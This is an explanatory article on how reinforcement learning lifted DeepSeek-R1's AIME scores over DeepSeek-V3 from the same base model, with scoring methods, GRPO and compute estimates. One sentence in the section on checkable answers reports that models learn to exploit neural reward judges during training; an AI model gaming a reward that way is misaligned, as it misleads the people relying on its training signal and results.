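# How reasoning training raised AIME and competition mathematics scores on an unchanged pretrained model

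## What AIME measures, and what it means to hold the pretrained model fixed

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for strong secondary-school students, held in the United States every year since 1983. In 2024 and 2025, AI developers made it a standard test of large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Scores rose quickly, and several of the largest jumps came without any known new pretraining, the long and usually costliest first stage of training. Developers trained an existing network further, mostly by rewarding correct answers, and let it write much longer solutions.

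The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the same pretrained network. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 solved 80% of the problems on the 2024 exam, while V3 solved 39%. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a similarly large gain in mathematics and science from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o. How much the added training cost, how much of the gain comes from longer answers, and whether the gain holds on new exams are separate questions. The answers depend on how people score the exam and count the compute.

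### The exam and the students who sit it

Students qualify for AIME through two easier contests, the AMC 10 and the AMC 12. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 entrants and the top 5% of AMC 12 entrants. The exam has 15 problems in roughly increasing order of difficulty, covering subjects such as algebra, geometry, number theory and probability. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. Students may not use calculators. Each correct answer earns one point, and wrong or blank answers earn none.

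In the first problem of a 2003 AIME exam, students must find $k+n$, where $((3!)!)!/3! = k \cdot n!$ and $n$ is as large as possible. Since $3! = 6$ and $6! = 720$, the left side is $720!/6 = 120 \cdot 719!$, so the answer is $120 + 719 = 839$. This problem is at the easy end of the exam, and most students who reach the last few problems can't solve them.

Through 2026 there were two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, a few days apart, and a student could take only one. MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II* (2024) describes them as having "different questions of equal difficulty", but average scores can differ. In 2016 students averaged 5.83 on AIME I and 4.43 on AIME II, though some of that gap may be because different students took each exam. AI developers usually pool the two exams into one set of 30 problems, and "AIME 2024" normally means that set. Each problem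 is then worth 3.3 percentage points, and a gap of one or two problems between models may be chance. From 2027 there will be one exam a year, so each problem in a new year's set will be worth 6.7 points.

From 2014 to 2026, the average score on an AIME paper stayed between 4.3 and 6.6 out of 15. The averages for the two 2024 papers were 5.89 and 5.45, or about 38% of the problems, so DeepSeek-V3 was already level with the average invited student before DeepSeek released R1. Scores near R1's 80% are rare among humans. In MAA's *2010 AIME I* (2010), 94 of 3,618 students, or 2.6%, got 12 or more of the 15 problems right, and three got all 15. The comparison is loose because a student has three hours and one attempt, but it helps show what the scores mean.

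### Why checkable answers matter twice

Because each answer is an integer, a program can mark it by comparing the final number in the model's output with the key. The same comparison can serve as a training signal. DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, and gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper explains that the team left proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is hard to determine. The team also avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

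AIME is therefore a favourable place to look for gains from this kind of training, because the exam and the reward have almost the same form. Epoch AI found that reasoning models scored well above the trend of other models on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the same style, but had barely any advantage on a test of creative fiction or on one of guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that the difference arises because mathematics answers can be clearly verified and laboratories put effort into mathematics. A forty-point rise on AIME is thus poor evidence of an equal rise elsewhere. The exam and the training also check only the final answer, so an unsound derivation that reaches the right integer earns full marks in both.

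### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3). The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not been trained specifically to follow instructions or work through problems at length. All later training is called post-training.

The conventional recipe has two steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) then has the model attempt problems and adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Starting with SFT is conventional but not required. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model.

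DeepSeek's algorithm shows what "adjusts towards" means in practice. For each problem the model produced 16 rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$, and each rollout received an advantage, a measure of how it did relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Based on this reward alone, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem about getting the answer right, so the method can only work on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

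A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. DeepSeek didn't tell R1-Zero to write at length, but under RL its chain of thought grew steadily longer, with more checking and more abandoned approaches. A reasoning model is one that has had this kind of training and writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

### One model, three scores

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Developers therefore sample many attempts and have several ways of turning them into a score.

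Pass@1 is the average share of problems solved in a single attempt. With $k$ attempts at a problem, and $p_i$ equal to 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 if not, the pass@1 for that problem is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

and the exam score is the average over problems. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of the $k$ attempts is correct. Majority voting, written cons@k (for "consensus"), submits the most frequent of the $k$ answers and marks only that one. Here is an invented exam of four problems with eight attempts at each:

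| Problem | The eight answers | Pass@1 | Cons@8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 right, 2 wrong | 75% | right | solved |
| B | 3 right, 5 wrong and all different | 37.5% | right | solved |
| C | 1 right, 5 with the same wrong number, 2 other wrong numbers | 12.5% | wrong | solved |
| D | 8 wrong | 0% | wrong | not solved |
| **Exam** | | **31%** | **50%** | **75%** |

The same 32 attempts give a score of 31%, 50% or 75%, depending on the scoring method. Majority voting gets problem B right because the wrong answers differ from one another, but it gets C wrong because the wrong answers agree. A user could apply majority voting in practice, with eight times the compute, because it needs no answer key. Pass@8 needs the key to identify a correct answer among the eight, so it is better read as a measure of what a model is capable of solving than as an exam result.

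DeepSeek confusingly described its AIME method as "pass@k evaluation" but reported pass@1, which it calculated by averaging the results of 64 sampled answers per problem. It reported cons@64 separately. Averaging removes most of the luck of a single attempt, but the score still depends on the same small set of problems.

### Counting compute

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover nearly all the relevant estimates.

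Pretraining costs about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. As a token passes through, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters takes a backward pass that costs about twice as much, another 4. The word "active" matters because some networks use only part of themselves for any given token: DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Its pretraining therefore took about

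$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

In RL, the model generates the text it is trained on. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, since it needs only a forward pass, and training on that token takes about 6 more, for a total of 8. A rollout of 10,000 tokens on a network of DeepSeek-V3's size therefore takes roughly $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. About 1.1 billion such rollouts would equal the pretraining compute.

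These rough rules undercount long rollouts because they leave out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's system also ran each rollout through a reference copy of the model to keep the trained version from drifting too far, which adds another 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Generation produces one token at a time and tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so an RL run can take up a larger share of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) than of FLOP. Any figure for RL compute as a percentage of pretraining therefore needs to specify which unit it uses.

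### Curves of score against compute

Within a family of models, more pretraining compute generally goes with higher benchmark scores. A compute-indexed curve is a fitted curve that expresses this relation, with training compute as the input and benchmark score as the output. Epoch AI fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays low at first, climbs through the middle and flattens near the top. A simple version is

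$$S(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_{10} C)}}$$

where $C$ is pretraining compute, $S$ is the share of problems solved, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data.

Such a curve makes it possible to measure improvements that did not come from pretraining. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an improvement is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same rise in score. Epoch AI estimates it by using the curve to find the pretraining compute that would produce the reasoning model's score, then dividing by the ordinary model's pretraining compute. Suppose a curve passes through 10% at $10^{25}$ FLOP and 50% at $10^{26}$. If a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP of pretraining goes from 10% to 50% after reasoning training, the CEG is 10.

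The larger pretraining run in this calculation is hypothetical, and for a very large CEG there may not be enough text in the world to carry it out. The estimate also becomes fragile near the top of the curve, where solving a couple more problems can multiply the estimated compute by an enormous factor.

### What a shared base model does and does not settle

Two language models normally differ in size, architecture, pretraining text and pretraining compute, and any of these could explain why one beats the other on AIME. When both are built from the same base model, they share all of these, so the gap must come from something that happened after pretraining. Such comparisons are about the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the public evidence on frontier models.

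Comparing scores before and after reasoning training works only if both models share the same base. This is clear for DeepSeek, which states that V3 and R1 both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base. For OpenAI's models, outsiders have to infer the base. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1 and considers it very possible that the later o3 came from a different model, GPT-4.1. Even models with the same base can differ in post-training, the number of tokens written per answer, and evaluation settings.

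DeepSeek-V3 went through its own SFT and RL, and R1's recipe combined several rounds of both, so the gap between their scores cannot isolate the effect of RL. V3 also had some reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, which was built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. If that raised V3's AIME score, the gap understates what reasoning training added.

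Longer answers use more inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to respond to a question. By the 2-FLOP rule, an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute to produce. Epoch AI acknowledges, as a limitation of its own estimates, that reasoning models do better partly because they work for longer on each question, so calculating a CEG as if the whole gain came from training mixes two causes. They are hard to separate because the training also taught the model to use the extra length.

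Evaluation settings are the easiest of the three to overlook. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token). Always taking the most probable token made long answers more repetitive and the scores less stable. R1 was also sensitive to the prompt, and did consistently worse when it included worked examples. A lower cap, a different prompt or a majority vote in place of pass@1 can each change a score without any change to the model. These differences affect comparisons between companies more than comparisons within one. The DeepSeek team had trouble accessing OpenAI's o1 from mainland China, so the o1 score in its results table comes from OpenAI's own reports.

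## DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1: how the score rose

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base using only RL, and its AIME 2024 score rose by 62 percentage points during that training. Because R1-Zero had no other post-training, this rise is the clearest record of what RL did to the base model. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base through a longer process that alternated imitation with RL, and its final score was only two points higher.

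### One step of R1-Zero's training

DeepSeek put each question into a short template that asked for the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The template had no advice on how to solve problems, because DeepSeek wanted to see which methods the model would arrive at by itself. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check all the answers. Training repeated this loop:

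1. DeepSeek took 32 questions.
2. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, or 512 rollouts in all. It sampled at a temperature of 1, so the attempts differed.
3. A program gave each rollout an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for using the markers, with equal weight.
4. The program turned each rollout's total reward into an advantage relative to its group of 16.
5. DeepSeek updated the model's parameters using these advantages.

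*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Suppose a correct answer and good formatting each earn 1 point. Of 16 rollouts on one question, 4 are correct and well formatted (2 points each), 10 are wrong but well formatted (1 point), and 2 are wrong and badly formatted (0 points). The mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.60, so the advantages are about +1.46, −0.21 and −1.88. The update pushes the model strongly towards the correct solutions and strongly away from the badly formatted ones, while the well-formatted wrong answers have little effect.

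Once every rollout follows the format, the advantages depend only on $p$, the share of the group that is correct:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one rollout in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +0.26 for each correct rollout when 15 are correct. A rare success on a hard question is therefore weighted heavily, although the group as a whole gives the strongest signal when half its rollouts are correct. Some later teams discard questions that the model always or never solves, since these give no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, used a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

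The full quantity that GRPO maximises for a question also limits how far the model can move:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two models differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model on each batch before generating more. The clip removes any benefit from making a good rollout more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as it was. For the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit. It had found that lower values could cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

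The last term penalizes the model for drifting from the reference copy. DeepSeek measured the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted it by $\beta = 0.001$. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point.

GRPO's main advantage is that it takes less compute than the older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually needs a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial solution, and GRPO does not. That prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought because the model may later reverse what it has written. But when DeepSeek compared the algorithms on competition problems with a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so the choice of algorithm is probably not the main reason the scores rose.

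### How the score climbed

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, covering 332,800 questions (counting repeats) and about 5.3 million rollouts. AIME 2024 pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. With majority voting over 16 samples, the score reached 86.7%, or 26 problems.

DeepSeek's account of the training questions is less clear. It says the run made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but it lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published commentary on the study, says that the training data was not disclosed clearly and that the work is difficult to reproduce. The mismatch supports that complaint but doesn't cast doubt on the scores.

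The model mastered easier problems first. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. The base model could already solve more than half of the level 5 problems, so it had considerable mathematical ability before RL began.

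Over the same period the solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words that suggest checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model discovering reflection without being taught. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, one of the study's peer reviewers, from Arizona State University, says it is premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. His caution seems right here, because a word count can't show whether the checking helps.

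At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the solutions jumped. This is probably because a rollout that hits the limit stops before its final answer and gets no reward for accuracy, however good its reasoning. The old limit would have cut off some of the model's longest solutions, and training would then have made long solutions less likely. If the jump was as sudden as DeepSeek describes, the parameters can't have changed much across it, so some of the 62-point gain came from room to write more rather than from better reasoning at a given length.

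### Why there are two scores for R1-Zero

The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* reports a final pass@1 of 71.0% for R1-Zero, while a longer, revised version reports 77.9%. The revised version also gives the count of 10,400 steps and the change in the length limit, whereas the preprint describes R1-Zero's training only as "thousands of RL steps". After peer review, Nature published the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025).

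Most of R1-Zero's other scores are the same in both versions. It scores 95.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and on two programming tests it scores 50.0% (LiveCodeBench) and earns a rating of 1444 (Codeforces). Its majority-vote score on AIME is also the same, although the preprint used 64 samples. Besides AIME pass@1, the only result in the preprint's R1-Zero table that changed is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which went from 73.3% to 75.8%. A substantially different checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) would normally change all of these scores at least slightly, so they fit poorly with the obvious explanation that DeepSeek first reported a checkpoint from before the limit changed and later reported the end of the run. DeepSeek may have rerun only some of the tests on the final model, or evaluated the same model differently. With the older figure,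 the rise is 55 points instead of 62.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was bad at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages and published scores for each intermediate checkpoint, including scores on the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO).

| Checkpoint | Starting point | Training in this stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 |
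|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL only | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of "cold-start" examples | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning questions | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning and general questions | 79.8% | 78.8% |

DeepSeek trained Dev1 from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, so the drop from 77.9% to 59.0% is a difference between two separately trained models. It fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long, readable solutions, called cold-start data because they gave the next round of RL a better starting point. This raised the score 43 points from the base model's 15.6%. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's lower score relative to R1-Zero to the small size of the set.

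That gain came from imitating examples that came largely from RL. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per question from R1-Zero and kept the readable ones with the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model used these as a pattern for rewriting more, and people checked the results. Training a fresh copy of the base model on a few thousand of these cleaned-up solutions was enough to give it much of the benefit of RL.

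DeepSeek repeated this on a larger scale for Dev3. It sampled solutions from the model produced by the first RL stage and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside description of the recipe, also notes that this stage started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Dev3 therefore reached 78.1% before DeepSeek had applied any RL to that model's parameters. The final RL stage took 1,700 steps and added 1.7 points, about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. The gain was much larger on tests of user preference such as ArenaHard, where the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3.

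R1 acquired most of its mathematical skill through SFT on solutions that earlier RL runs had produced, so it would be misleading to describe it as V3 with RL on top. RL was still necessary to produce those solutions, and DeepSeek argues that long reasoning patterns would have stayed largely unexplored without it.

R1 also never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO, finishing nine points behind. One possible cause is the length limit, which DeepSeek raised above 32,768 tokens for R1-Zero but kept at 32,768 in R1's first RL stage. Another is a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. The length limit seems more likely, because when DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and only programming got slightly worse.

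### Which score to count from

DeepSeek's comparison of the four models gives no mathematics scores for the base model. The AIME score usually cited for it, 15.6%, comes from the start of R1-Zero's training, when the model was still the base model, answering in R1-Zero's template. The table below also includes three tests outside mathematics: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), DROP (questions about passages of text) and IF-Eval (following explicit instructions).

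| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 (start of R1-Zero's run) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | – | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | – | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| DROP | 89.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| IF-Eval | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The AIME score rose 62 points from the base model to R1-Zero and 41 points from V3 to R1. The 62-point gain measures the effect of RL alone on a pretrained network. The 41-point gain compares two finished models, so it is closer to what a user would have noticed when switching from V3 to R1. It is also the natural figure to use alongside results for other companies' chat models, which have also been through ordinary post-training.

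The base model is an imperfect baseline because it has not learned to follow instructions. Some of its failures in the R1-Zero template may have come from badly presented answers rather than bad mathematics. RL could have fixed those quickly, in which case the 62-point gain would overstate the improvement in reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't break down the early errors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

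The V3 and R1 scores were probably measured with different limits on answer length. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3's score as 39.2%, with answers capped at 8,192 tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and results averaged over 16 runs. The later R1 paper lists the same score for V3 beside R1's, but describes a cap of 32,768 tokens and 64 samples per problem. V3's scores on MATH-500 and CNMO are also identical in the two papers, so DeepSeek probably reused the old results. If so, R1 could write four times as much as V3. The higher cap matters for R1, which used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of 2024 competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It would probably have helped V3 less, because DeepSeek had trained V3 to be concise.

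Scores outside mathematics generally rose much less, partly because some were already high. MMLU and DROP scores were already near 90%, but on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1 gained eight points over V3. Even in mathematics, the MATH-500 score rose by only seven points because V3 had started at 90%. On IF-Eval, R1-Zero scored 12 points below its base model, and the later stages of R1's recipe more than recovered the loss. The large gains were mostly in mathematics and competitive programming, where DeepSeek had plenty of questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek says it did little RL on software engineering because the evaluations took so long, and that R1 showed no huge improvement over V3 there.

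### V3 had already learned from a reasoning model

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how V3 learned from an earlier version of R1. The team used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to generate data on mathematics, competitive programming and logic puzzles. The solutions were accurate but overthought, badly formatted and too long.

DeepSeek wanted V3 to gain R1's accuracy without its long responses. For each subject, it trained an expert model by SFT and RL on two versions of the data. One paired each problem with its original response, and the other paired it with the internal R1 model's response and added an instruction to reflect and verify. After hundreds of RL steps, the expert's responses showed some of R1's patterns even without the instruction. DeepSeek then sampled solutions from the experts and fine-tuned V3 on the good ones. Training one model on another's outputs in this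 way is a form of distillation.

DeepSeek tested this data on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. The model scored 74.6% on MATH-500 after training on short solutions and 83.2% after training on the distilled ones, while its average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. DeepSeek credits the same technique for V3's lead over other chat models in mathematics. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.3% for the next-best model in DeepSeek's comparison.

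The 41-point gap between V3 and R1 therefore probably understates the gain from reasoning training, but by how much is hard to estimate. DeepSeek reported the V2.5 experiment only for MATH-500 and a programming test, and an 8.6-point gain on MATH-500 can't be converted into AIME points. V2.5 also has a different base model. To find out, DeepSeek would have to train V3-Base into a chat model without any data from a reasoning model and then test it on AIME.

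V3 also contributed to R1. DeepSeek used V3 to polish R1's cold-start examples and to judge some of the solutions in the 800,000-example set, and it reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. V3 and R1 are better thought of as two models built from the same base, each trained with help from the other, than as a "before" and an "after".

### What the base model had already read

Starting from the base model avoids the problem with V3's fine-tuning, but not every outside influence. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it had noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The pretraining text also included a lot of mathematics and code, which exposed the model to many examples of worked reasoning. DeepSeek thinks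 this is partly why the method worked, because the base model could already produce plausible solutions and RL could reinforce the good ones.

These admissions don't mean that R1-Zero copied o1. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as V3-Base's knowledge cutoff, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so the answers from OpenAI models in the pretraining text should have come from earlier, non-reasoning models. DeepSeek also denied that R1 learned by copying other companies' models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outsiders can't fully check this without the training data.

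As a partial control, DeepSeek applied about 10,000 steps of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. RL can therefore raise AIME scores even when the pretraining text contains no outputs from reasoning models, although the 14-point gain is far smaller than R1-Zero's.

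The size and quality of the base model probably explain much of that difference. In early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME from RL, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same approach later produced large gains with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set for this work, so it chose its methods partly by how well they did on AIME. That may have inflated the 2024 scores somewhat, but it can't account for most of the rise, since R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 exam, which appeared after its training.

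## DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1: how much compute the reinforcement learning took

Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used roughly 0.4% as many FLOP as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and about 4% as many GPU-hours. The later stages that produced R1 bring the total to about 5.5% of pretraining's GPU-hours. People still cite Epoch AI's estimate of about 20%, which it made before DeepSeek published the details.

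### The count in GPU-hours

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. For the whole pretraining text, that makes

$$14.8 \times 180{,}000 \approx 2.66 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

DeepSeek gave no such figure for R1 until the Nature version of the paper, whose supplement revealed the training cost for the first time, as Scientific American reported. R1-Zero trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 trained on the same number for about 80 hours:

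$$512 \times 198 \approx 101{,}000 \qquad\qquad 512 \times 80 \approx 41{,}000$$

Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. Because both projects used the same kind of chip, their hours are directly comparable.

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 100% |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 4.5% |
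| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| **R1-Zero, data and R1 together** | **147,000** | **$294,000** | **5.5%** |

R1-Zero belongs in the total because R1's first fine-tuning examples came largely from it, even though DeepSeek trained R1 from a fresh copy of the base model. The 5.5% also includes some SFT, because DeepSeek doesn't split R1's 41,000 GPU-hours between RL and SFT. The SFT part was probably small, at about 2,000 GPU-hours if it ran at V3's pretraining speed. That estimate assumes 9 to 13 billion tokens, since DeepSeek trained two or three times on roughly 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each.

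DeepSeek used more GPU-hours to extend V3's context window to 128,000 tokens than for all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. V3's own post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, and the recorded post-training for R1-Zero and R1 together took about 29 times as many.

DeepSeek calculated the dollar figures in both papers by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so they add no information about compute, and the share in dollars is the same 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses a price range of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the cost of the R1 project between about $220,000 and $440,000.

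### The count in FLOP

DeepSeek doesn't give a FLOP figure for the RL, but it published nearly everything needed to calculate one. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each came to about 5.32 million rollouts. If the average rollout had 8,000 tokens, the model generated about 42.6 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token (2 for generating the token and 6 for training on it), the RL took

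$$(42.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 8 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Pretraining took about $3.29 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the RL share is 0.38%. The parameter count cancels out of this ratio, which leaves a simple comparison of tokens:

$$\text{RL share} = \frac{8 \times 42.6 \text{ billion}}{6 \times 14.8 \text{ trillion}} \approx 0.38\%$$

The average rollout length is the least certain input. *DeepSeek-R1* plots it over the course of training but doesn't state a mean. From the graph in the preprint, Epoch AI estimated that rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens over roughly the first 8,000 steps and had reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of that period. The length then jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit at step 8,200. If rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens before that step and 15,000 after it, the average for the whole run would be about 6,300. For the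 whole run to average 8,000, the last 2,200 steps would have to average nearly 23,000, so 8,000 is probably a high estimate.

The factor of 8 is more likely too low than too high, because it omits the pass through the reference copy of the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this pass in its count for GRPO, which brings the total to 10.

Attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones, adds more arithmetic. V3's unusual attention mechanism saves memory but needs more arithmetic during generation. Epoch AI calculates that attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters once there are 5,000 earlier tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Over a rollout of $L$ tokens, the average token has $L/2$ earlier ones, so attention multiplies the arithmetic for generation by about $1 + L/10{,}000$. The other passes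 process a whole rollout at once and can use a form of the calculation that needs less arithmetic. The last column below still applies the full multiplier to every pass, so its estimate is deliberately high.

| Average rollout | Tokens generated | 8 FLOP | 10 FLOP, with reference copy | 10 FLOP, plus attention in every pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.34% |
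| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 0.38% | 0.48% | 0.86% |
| 16,000 tokens | 85 billion | 0.77% | 0.96% | 2.5% |

The table treats all rollouts as equally long. A mixture of short and long ones with the same average would need somewhat more compute, because attention compute grows with the square of the length. Even so, it's hard to get R1-Zero's share much above 1% with plausible lengths.

This calculation uses DeepSeek's figure of 512 rollouts per step, where a step is a single update of the model. The model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, and if each of the 10,400 steps had used all of them, the RL would have taken 16 times as many FLOP, or about 6% of pretraining. The GPU-hours also support the smaller number. If each step had used 8,192 rollouts of 8,000 tokens, the chips would have had to do about 60% more arithmetic per hour than they did in pretraining, which is very unlikely for RL.

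R1's own training compute is harder to estimate because DeepSeek gives the length of R1's second RL stage (1,700 steps) but not its first. If R1's 41,000 GPU-hours produced as many FLOP per hour as R1-Zero's did, they would add about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. R1-Zero and R1 together would then have taken about 0.5% of V3's pretraining compute by the 8-FLOP count.

### Why the share in GPU-hours is ten times larger

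The H800s did about a tenth as much counted arithmetic per hour in R1-Zero's RL as in V3's pretraining. Dividing FLOP by chip-seconds gives about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second per chip for pretraining and $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ for RL. Epoch AI puts an H800's maximum speed at $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so utilisation (the share of that maximum achieved) was about 23% in pretraining and 2.3% in RL.

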